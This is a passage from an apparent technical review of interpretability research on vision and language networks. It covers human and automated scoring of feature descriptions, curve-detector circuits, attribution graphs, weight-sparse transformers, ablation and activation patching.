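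The flaw affects the comparison between networks. In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ViT-B/32 is about 27 points above its new baseline for guessing and ResNet-50 is only 23 points above its own, so the order reverses.

Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers using two tasks in which participants had no wrong answer to eliminate. Two of the transformers had learned from labelled photographs. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were foundation models, which developers train on large collections of images for general use. The researchers tested sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. They recruited about 440 people and analysed 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their quality checks. For each feature, participants saw a generated image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps showing where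 it was active in those photographs.

In the first task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on p, the share of pixels in the heatmap with a lower value than the clicked one, and on p_μ, the same share for the heatmap's average value:

s = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p is less than p_μ
s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

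For example, if the average value is higher than 70% of the pixel values and a person clicks on a pixel whose value is higher than 91% of them, the score is 0.85. A pixel with the average value always scores 0.5, whether the feature is active in one small spot or across most of the image, so the scores are comparable across networks.

In the second task, participants described the feature in their own words. The researchers used other networks to measure how closely each description matched the images and how closely different people's descriptions agreed.

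| Network | Clicking score (%) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models, which are about the same size. Participants were most confident about DINOv2 (last column), although it was the network on which they clicked least accurately and agreed least. This is a reason to be cautious about any method that asks people how well they understand something.

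Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a network performs, which is harder to accept because they tested only six networks. Most of the correlations they report between interpretability and performance on image classification and segmentation are moderately or strongly negative, the largest being −0.77, but the sample is too small to tell these from chance. Their scores also depend on how well each sparse autoencoder worked, so a poor one could make a network look less interpretable than it is.

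### One rater and a rubric

In language research, people more often rated explanations than made predictions from them. The Anthropic team that wrote the DNA program also had one member score 162 neurons and features from a small one-layer language model, without knowing which were which. The rubric allowed up to 14 points, based on the rater's confidence in an explanation, how well it fitted the activations and the effect on the model's next word, and how specific it was.

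In response to criticism of relying on the strongest examples, the team divided each activation range into 11 equal intervals and scored examples from different intervals separately, 412 in all. The median score was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis for a typical neuron. Explanations fitted the higher intervals better than the lower ones, which the team took as a possible sign that its features were slightly wrong.

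A gap of 12 points is large, and hiding the source of each example removed an obvious bias. But the result depends on the judgement of one person, who was an author of the study. The rubric also measures how convincing an explanation seems, so a rater who is confidently wrong, as many of Colin and colleagues' participants were about DINOv2, can still award a high score. The team said it trusted human judgement more than any other measure it had, but that rating by hand was too slow to cover many features.

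### One model describes, another predicts

Earlier that year, OpenAI had published a way to do without the rater. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. First, GPT-4 saw passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description. Then GPT-4 received only the description and new passages, and predicted the activation on each token. Finally, the researchers calculated the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. If a_t is the real activation on token t, s_t is the prediction, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is:

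r = Σ_t (a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √[ Σ_t (a_t − ā)² · Σ_t (s_t − s̄)² ]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated. Scale doesn't affect the score, so predictions that are all half the correct size still score 1.

*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* applied the method to sparse autoencoder features, and one of its examples shows how a description that is too narrow gets a lower score. A language model had described one feature as responding to the dollar sign. In a 14-token passage listing prices in three currencies, the feature's activation was 5.5 on the pound sign, 3.7 on the euro sign, 4.9 on the dollar sign and 0 on everything else. Predicting activation only on the dollar sign, as the description implies, would score 0.55 on this passage, while the description "currency symbols" would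 score 0.98. The dollar-sign description scored 0.38 on its full set of test passages.

Most of the GPT-2 descriptions did much worse. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reanalysed the data, gives an average score of about 0.15. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, which it took to mean that the description explained most of the neuron's strongest activity. A later count found about 1,700 such neurons, or 0.6% of the total. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its descriptions raised the scores, but people still wrote better descriptions.

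### What a high score can hide

Even the best-scoring descriptions were often wrong. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, 2023) took 300 of the neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. To find false positives, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron activated. To find false negatives, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them.

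On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the words that fitted its description, and the description covered 50% of the words that activated the neuron. One neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to four-digit years activated on 1959 in a sentence about Fidel Castro but not on 2003 in another sentence. The original scores did not predict which descriptions would pass, as their correlation with a score combining the two percentages was −0.1. The descriptions did contain information about their neurons, since the combined score fell from 0.56 to zero when Huang and colleagues paired them with randomly chosen neurons.

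The high scores came from an easy test. OpenAI had scored each description on ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test can reveal the mistake only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5%, so the description will almost certainly get a perfect score.

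Huang and colleagues applied a stricter standard by counting any activation above zero, while OpenAI had claimed only to explain the strongest ones. This difference may explain some of the words the descriptions missed, but not the words that fit a description and don't activate the neuron at all. Huang and colleagues also changed the neurons' activations during a task and found no evidence that the model used the neurons as the descriptions implied.

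### Scoring by yes or no

More recent studies usually test only whether a description predicts when a feature is active. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argued that a description should work as a classifier that separates text that activates a feature from text that doesn't. A typical sparse autoencoder feature is active in fewer than one in 10,000 passages, so predicting when it is active matters more than predicting how strongly.

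In a method called detection, a language model reads the description and a set of passages and decides which passages activate the feature. Each passage needs only a short answer, so researchers can include weak activations as well as strong ones. In a related method called fuzzing, the model sees passages with some words highlighted and judges whether those words are the ones that activate the feature. Researchers learn more by using both methods, because a description that names the right words but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

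Cheaper scoring also let Paulo and colleagues compare ways of choosing the examples a model uses to write its description. Using only the examples with the strongest activations produced short, specific descriptions that missed weaker activations. Sampling evenly across the activation range sometimes produced descriptions too broad to be useful. Detection scoring can measure this trade-off.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) scored each description on 50 passages from across the feature's activation range and 50 that did not activate it. Describing and scoring 540 features cost about $50. This is a fuller test than OpenAI's ten passages, but like OpenAI's, it can miss descriptions that are much too broad. If the inactive passages are a random sample, few of them will resemble even a broad description, so a model can easily reject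 them.

The scores are also less stable than their widespread use suggests. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeatedly scored about 250 features from each of two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured stability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

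A value of 1 means that each feature keeps its score when the procedure changes, and the researchers treated anything below 0.5 as poor. Detection was the most stable method overall. Its values on the two models were 0.82 and 0.93 when only the wording of the descriptions changed, and 0.75 and 0.85 when a different model wrote the descriptions. But when the researchers drew a new random set of examples from the same text, the values fell to 0.18 and 0.07. OpenAI's correlation score fell to about zero. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed.

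Low values can partly mean that the features were about equally interpretable to begin with. But the ten features with the highest detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another no more than chance would predict. Averages were much more stable. For one of the models, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different collections of text (guessing scores 0.5). An average over many features may therefore be repeatable, but one feature's score is weak evidence about that feature. Comparisons between types of sparse autoencoder are also doubtful, because the choice of procedure affected the scores more than the type did.

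### What happened to the human experiments

Automated scoring took over mainly because it costs less. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 neurons in InceptionV1 with people would cost about $25,000, or $3.50 a neuron. No experiment with volunteers could cover 1.5 million features of GPT-2, but EleutherAI, the research group that developed detection scoring, estimated that its system could interpret that many for $1,300, or less than a tenth of a cent each. Earlier automated methods would have cost about $200,000.

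Vision researchers have also automated their tests, but they had a large body of human results to compare against. The responses from the 2023 experiment are public. Colin and colleagues report that a later measure, which replaces the volunteers with a calculation of how similar the images look, correlates with human performance. In language research, Bills and colleagues paid contractors to write and score descriptions, and EleutherAI found that human and model descriptions were similar. These comparisons give some indication of the descriptions' quality, but they don't measure how accurately a person who reads one can predict what the feature will do. In their 2025 agenda for the field, Sharkey and colleagues still listed validating explanations without relying on researchers' intuition as an open problem.

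How much this matters depends on who will use the descriptions. If a language model will search millions of them for signs of a problem, its ability to use them is the right thing to test. If a person has to decide whether to trust a system based on what its features appear to represent, a model's success at detection is only indirect evidence that the person will understand the descriptions correctly.

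Colin and colleagues' study brought controlled human experiments back to vision, but recent human testing of language features has been much smaller in scale. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a visual tool that shows which passages activate a feature and how the feature relates to a text classifier's predictions and mistakes. Users can test a description, rather than just rate it, by typing their own text and seeing whether it activates the feature. Five doctoral students tried the tool in a pilot study.

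## Reading the weights and rebuilding the circuit

A description can predict when a neuron activates without explaining how the network computes the activation. To explain that, researchers have to read the weights. The most thorough attempt on an image classifier focused on ten neurons in the fifth layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, argued that each neuron detects curves at a different angle. They expected to understand these neurons in a week but spent months on them.

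### Seven arguments for ten neurons

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues listed seven arguments for curve detectors, the last three based on weights. Each one rules out a different mistake.

| Evidence | Finding | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | The generated images always contain curves, even with a term that pushes them to differ | The neuron responds to something that merely accompanies curves, such as clocks |
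| Photographs | Strong activations come from curves at the expected angle, moderate ones from flatter or tilted curves | A common second stimulus that the generated images missed |
| Drawn curves of known radius and angle | The angle matters a great deal, the radius much less, and colour and brightness hardly at all; straight lines and sharp corners have weaker effects | A texture detector, or a detector for any shape at the right angle |
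| Joint tuning (rotating a photograph) | As one neuron's activation falls, the next one's rises | Ten unrelated detectors that all happen to respond to curves |
| Weights from earlier layers | The weights spell out a way to detect curves | A different computation that gives the same results on the images tested |
| Use in later layers | Detectors for circles, spirals and 3D curvature take input from the ten neurons | A curve signal that the network doesn't use |
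| Weights set by hand | An artificial version responds much like the original | An explanation that sounds right but wouldn't work |

Arguments based on weights also offer some protection against deliberate tampering. Geirhos and colleagues altered networks to produce misleading pictures, but anyone who traced the weights into an altered neuron should have found the added classifier.

The evidence from photographs was the weakest part of the case. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images from across one neuron's activation range by hand, without seeing the activations. Strong activations reliably came from curves, but they were rare. The neuron was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that weakly activated it contained no curve that Cammarata could see. The team then weighted each activation by its size, as a rough measure of how much it affects later layers.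 By this measure, clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's output.

The team attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed, some of which showed up when they visualized what the earlier neurons had contributed. They may be right, but they used the neuron's own inputs to correct the labels that were supposed to test it. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the seven arguments can't rule out a second kind of stimulus that is rare or has only weak effects.

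The drawn curves also revealed that a barely visible change in a curve's angle or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The ten neurons left two wide gaps in the range of angles, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders later found features that fill such gaps. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats both the neurons and the autoencoder features as slices of one continuous representation of a curve's angle, and describes a new kind of dictionary that can capture all of it in a single block. If that is right, the neurons respond to curves but aren't ten separate features.

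### How InceptionV1 builds a curve

At each position p in the image, a neuron adds up the activations of earlier neurons at nearby positions:

a(p) = max(0, b + Σ_k Σ_d w_k(d) · a_k(p + d))

Here a_k is the activation of earlier neuron k, d runs over the 25 positions in a five-by-five grid, w_k(d) is the weight at that position, and b is a constant. (InceptionV1 does the calculation in two steps. The grids that Olah and colleagues printed multiply the steps together, which ignores one point where the network replaces negative numbers with zero.)

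In the grid of weights between a simple curve detector in the fourth layer and a full curve detector for the same angle in the fifth, the large positive weights form a curve. The later neuron therefore activates most strongly when the simple detector is active at every point along a longer curve. If the simple detector responds to curves facing the opposite way, the weights along the curve are negative. For a later neuron tuned to a different angle, the whole pattern is rotated.

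Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, traced the computation through the earlier layers:

1. Neurons in the first layer respond to edges and stripes at particular angles.
2. The next neurons combine these into rough line detectors.
3. Rough lines combine into better line detectors and simple curve detectors.
4. Lines and simple curves combine into the full curve detectors of the fifth layer.

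At each step, the positive weights lie along the shape that the later neuron detects and connect it to earlier neurons that detect pieces of that shape at matching angles.

The team then built a new network from this account, without copying InceptionV1's weights. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes how a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The network has about 50,000 weights, but most of them repeat a pattern at another angle, so a person has about 50 times less to understand.

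When the team tested both networks on drawn curves with a range of radii and angles, the artificial neurons' activations approximated those of the natural neurons. If the account had left out an essential step, the artificial neurons would probably have failed to detect curves at all. But they were less robust than the natural neurons to changes in colour and texture. Olah and colleagues also did not know the purpose of many smaller weights leading into InceptionV1's curve detectors. The artificial network confirms the main algorithm but provides little evidence about what those weights do.

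In 2020 Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. He also proposed that someone try to understand one network completely, since nobody had done this for any non-trivial network.

### What an attention head's weights reveal

Elhage and colleagues brought the same ambition to transformers in 2021. The amounts that an attention head takes from each position change with the text, but the rule for calculating them is fixed. For each pair of positions i and j, the head calculates a score:

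s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

The model turns the scores for position i into positive numbers A_ij that add up to 1. The matrix W_QᵀW_K therefore determines which positions the head attends to, and W_OW_V determines what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues called these the QK circuit and the OV circuit and interpreted them separately.

In a model with one layer of attention, researchers could multiply each circuit by the matrices that convert tokens into numbers and back, producing a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. These tables showed that the model had learned phrases such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". They also let researchers predict a mistake. Since separate tables control where an attention head attends and what it contributes, a head that makes both phrases more likely must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Olah and colleagues had wanted this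 kind of prediction from circuits. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so a researcher can inspect only a small selection.

In two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues worked out how an induction head finds the token to copy. Suppose the text is "A B … A". In the first layer, a head at the position of B attends to the token before it and adds a record of A to B's residual stream. At the second A, an induction head in the next layer attends to B because B's position carries that record, and copies B. The researchers could follow this in the weights because the first head's OV circuit feeds into the second head's QK circuit.

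In March 2022 Olsson, Elhage and colleagues published *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They explored the hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions by using earlier parts of the text. They found that these heads form during a short phase of training in which this ability suddenly improves. Like the case for curve detectors, theirs used several separate lines of evidence, but they had strong causal evidence only for small models without ordinary neurons. For larger models, most of their evidence was correlational.

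### A transformer explained in full

The nearest equivalent to *Curve Circuits* for a transformer concerned arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by 113. They found that it represents each number as angles on circles and adds the numbers by adding the angles. It can do so with multiplication and the standard identity, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k:

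cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

There is a similar identity for the sine. The score of each possible answer c is then approximately:

score(c) = Σ_k α_k · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Every cosine equals 1 when c is the correct answer. With only one value of k, some wrong answer would score 0.998. The network uses five values of k, and each gives high scores to different wrong answers, so only the correct answer scores highly on all five.

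The researchers found this structure in both the weights and the activations. Removing the five frequencies ruined the network's performance, while removing the others did not. They could also test their explanation on every possible input because there are only 12,769 pairs of numbers, whereas researchers studying curve detectors could never test every image. But the network wasn't a language model, and it had learned a single task with a known mathematical structure. The result shows that people can fully explain some transformers, but not that the method would work on a model trained on ordinary text.

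### Tracing a substitute model

The weights of large language models are harder to read, partly because of superposition. If features have overlapping directions, multiplying the weights between them can give apparent connections that serve no function in the network, even between features that are never active together. Researchers call this interference, and it affects a huge number of feature pairs in a large dictionary.

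Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with this by studying one prompt at a time, so they could ignore inactive features. They also replaced all the model's layers of ordinary neurons with a type of transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to produce a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the layer's activations. In the Anthropic version, each feature can contribute to the output of every later layer. In a small 18-layer model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of tests, which excluded easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reports a similar figure, 59%, for its own transcoder.

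To study a prompt, the team adds correction terms to the substitute for whatever it gets wrong and fixes the attention amounts A_ij at the values from the original model. The output then matches the original exactly. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that were active and how they affected each other. An arrow from feature s to feature t has this strength:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

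Here a_s is the activation of feature s, and w(s→t) is the total weight along all direct paths from s to t. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so the graph fully explains why each feature was active in the substitute. A typical graph is too large to read. Removing the less important features leaves about a tenth of them but loses 20% of the behaviour explained. The remaining graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, and researchers sort the features into labelled groups by hand.

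*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method, with 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning. When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

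Lindsey and colleagues got graphs that they themselves judged satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from these. Even in those cases, they wrote, they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The correction terms guarantee that the substitute model gives the same output as the original on the prompt, so this match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

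Fixing the attention amounts also leaves the QK circuits out of the graph. The graph includes the OV circuits, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model an invented name and the start of its acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The word "National" hardly mattered in the graph, probably because it mainly affected where the heads attended.

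They also tried to read the substitute's weights directly, without choosing a prompt, as one can for curve detectors. Interference often made these weights harder to interpret than the graphs, but the approach worked for adding small numbers.

### Replacement models return to vision

Vision researchers have since borrowed the idea. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of three vision transformers, and people annotated 6,600 of the features. The second layer of one network contained curve detectors that together covered the full range of angles. This is evidence for universality, since InceptionV1 also has curve detectors despite its very different structure.

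An image gives a vision transformer hundreds of tokens, so a graph of every connection between them would be enormous. The researchers instead averaged each feature over the whole image and followed it from layer to layer through the residual stream, without modelling attention separately. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, their circuits reproduced 94% of the first network's score for an image's class, and 82% to 85% for the other two networks. Circuits made of neurons reached at most 61%. In a stricter test, the researchers switched off a circuit's features in one layer, and the activations of its features in later layers fell by only a little over half. The averaging also discards position, whereas the printed grids in InceptionV1 were informative because they showed where each piece of a curve had to be.

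### What the move to language cost

In 2020 Olah counted about ten researchers from several institutions who were working on circuits, mostly in InceptionV1. Because they shared one small network, one researcher could use another's result about line detectors to explain curves, and anyone could check a claim by looking up the same neuron. Attribution graphs are harder to build on because each one covers a single prompt and depends on a particular transcoder. Other researchers also couldn't inspect Claude's weights, although Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models whose weights are public. Lindsey and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. This is a weaker check than rebuilding the circuit by hand, because a change can have the predicted effect even if the graph leaves out much of the computation.

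In return, researchers could study behaviour that matters to people who use or oversee language models. For example, Lindsey and colleagues asked whether Claude plans a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line. In about half the poems they examined, features for possible rhyming words were active before the line began, and changing those features changed how the line ended.

### Training models with readable weights

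Another approach is to train a language model so that its weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models this way on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The team wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one, fixing everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. Switching off a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on the circuit's task.

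One circuit, with 12 parts and nine connections, closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer has one neuron that is active for any quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, so the model produces the matching mark. The diagram includes every weight the circuit needs, much as the printed grids did for curves.

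The researchers used another circuit to predict the model's mistakes before testing for them. The model determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should therefore make it close too many, and a very long list should dilute the signal and make it close too few. Both predictions were correct, and dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

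These results come closer to the standard of *Curve Circuits* than the attribution graphs do, but for much simpler behaviour. Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The circuit that counts brackets has many connections to the rest of the model, and the team doubted that anyone could have traced it without knowing the task in advance. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, so the team does not expect them to compete with leading models.

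*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights in such models can be interpreted without a task to guide the search. The models tested included one of the OpenAI models and Pythia-70m, a small dense model. In weight-sparse models, a substantial share of the nonzero weights had individual explanations that passed the researchers' checks, a far larger share than in dense models.

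Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with linear maps that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and mapped that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark instead of a double one. A second experiment, on Python's colons and line breaks, had a weaker effect. The team calls both results preliminary.

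## Switching parts off and swapping activations

The simplest way to test whether a network relies on one of its parts is to switch the part off and see what changes. Researchers call this ablation, and it requires no theory of how the part works. In 2018, vision researchers were already arguing about what ablation shows, two years before language researchers began swapping activations between prompts.

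### Do selective neurons matter?

People who interpreted neurons through pictures usually assumed that a neuron with a clear preference was important to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption for neurons that prefer one class of image. If μ_max is a neuron's average activation on its favourite class and μ_other is its average on all the other classes, its selectivity is:

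selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

Morcos and colleagues scored each neuron's class selectivity from 0, for a neuron equally active for every class, to 1, for a neuron active for only one class. They also fixed each neuron at zero in turn and measured how much worse the network did. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the more selective neurons tended to matter less (the correlation was −0.428), mainly because of the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, selective neurons mattered no more than the others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective neurons, or the images that best activate them, might be misleading. They measured selectivity only for classes, and acknowledged that the result might not hold for selectivity to features such as curves.

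Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that an average over all classes hides the damage to individual classes. In a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they switched off a neuron that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. A 23-point loss on one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the neurons in the same layer, switching off that neuron alone lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, and the largest drop on any one class tended to be greater for more selective neurons. The two findings can both be true because selectivity predicts which classes a neuron matters for, but not how much it matters overall.

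Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, also tested whether a few neurons are enough to recognize a type of place. They used VGG-16, another place classifier, and ranked the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer by how much each one mattered for recognizing ski resorts. The top four respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They measured how accurately the network told ski resorts from other places, a task on which guessing scores 50%.

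| Neurons switched off | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% |

The researchers ranked the neurons on one set of images and measured accuracy on another, so the result doesn't come from picking neurons that happened to matter most on the test images. Across all 365 classes, removing a class's top 20 neurons reduced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

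Ablation shows what a trained network relies on, which may differ from what it had to learn. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes this point and adds that ablating single neurons can mislead if several neurons carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos avoided both problems by penalizing selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they found that networks largely did not need selective neurons and sometimes performed better with fewer of them. A bed neuron can therefore matter a great deal in one network without being necessary in every network that recognizes bedrooms.

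### Adding and removing objects

Image generators made causal tests easier to see. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied networks that turn random numbers into pictures of churches, kitchens and other scenes. They found neurons whose activity matched the position of an object in the picture, then forced groups of them off and on. For a group U and an object c, they defined the average causal effect as:

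effect(U → c) = average amount of c with U forced on − average amount of c with U forced off

A separate network labelled the pixels of the generated pictures to measure how much of each object they contained. In the later study, switching off the 20 neurons that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels from pictures of churches. The generator filled the gaps with the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden.

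The 2018 team also looked for neurons that were active where pictures had visible flaws. Switching off 20 of these improved a standard measure of realism from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while switching off 20 random neurons left it at 43.17. The comparison shows that the improvement depended on which neurons were switched off.

Other results were harder to interpret. In pictures of conference rooms, ablation could remove most people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only shrank. Bau and colleagues suggested that the generator had learned that a conference room must have chairs. Neurons outside the ablated group may also draw chairs. The 2020 study gives some support to this explanation, since a kitchen generator could produce windows even when its window neuron was inactive. Activating 20 door neurons added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited each building,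 but almost never to trees or the sky. The neurons therefore help to cause doors, but later layers determine whether a door appears.

### Swapping activations between two prompts

Setting an activation to zero removes all the information it carries. When a language model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations contain information about the landmark, the language of the sentence and the kind of answer required. An ablation that ruins the answer could have removed any of these. Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an activation with one from a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while using activations from an Italian version of the sentence finds parts that deal with language.

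Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure, which takes three runs. The score is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome", and the numbers here are invented:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations. The score is 4.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The score is −2.
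3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head with the saved output from step 1. The score is 1.

The normalized effect of that head is:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.5

An effect of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean score. Here, restoring one head recovers half the difference between the prompts. A negative effect means the head's clean output pushes the model away from "Paris". Researchers repeat step 3 for every head or layer and plot the results.

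Researchers can also swap in the other direction, putting corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks the answer. The two directions can identify different parts. Suppose the answer depends on A and B together. Restoring only A in the corrupted run has no effect, because B is still wrong, but corrupting either one in the clean run ruins the answer. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one recovers the answer, and corrupting only one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that transformers contain both arrangements.

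A large effect from patching a part doesn't mean that the part computed most of the answer. Its saved activation already includes the results of everything before it, so patching one late neuron can restore the whole answer. To find out which parts influence each other directly, researchers can use path patching, which changes a single connection so that only one later part receives the new activation.

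### From gender bias to facts

Two groups introduced such swaps to language research in 2020. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) borrowed the idea from medical statistics. If a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, the aspirin may account for part of the drug's apparent effect. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as steps between a cause and its outcome, like the aspirin.

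In an example from Vig and colleagues, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the activation it had for "man". Researchers can run a network on the same sentence with and without an intervention, whereas nobody in medicine can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Vig and colleagues found that a small share of the model's parts accounted for much of the gender effect.

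*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) used activation swaps to test whether BERT followed a particular algorithm.

The technique became widely known in 2022 through *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, in which Meng, Bau and colleagues used it to study how a language model recalls facts. They called their version causal tracing. Instead of choosing a second prompt, they added random noise to the tokens that name the subject, so that GPT-2 XL no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored saved activations a few at a time. Restoring the layers of ordinary neurons had the largest effect in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name. They concluded that these layers recall facts about the subject, then edited their weights, in one case making the model behave as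 if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

The sharpness of that result depended on the noise. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment using 145 pairs of similar prompts instead of noise, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, and the peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. The largest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with paired prompts. They don't call the original peak an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks paired prompts gave sharper results. But they recommend paired prompts because noise can put the model into a state that no ordinary text produces, where some of its parts stop working normally.

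### A circuit for choosing a name

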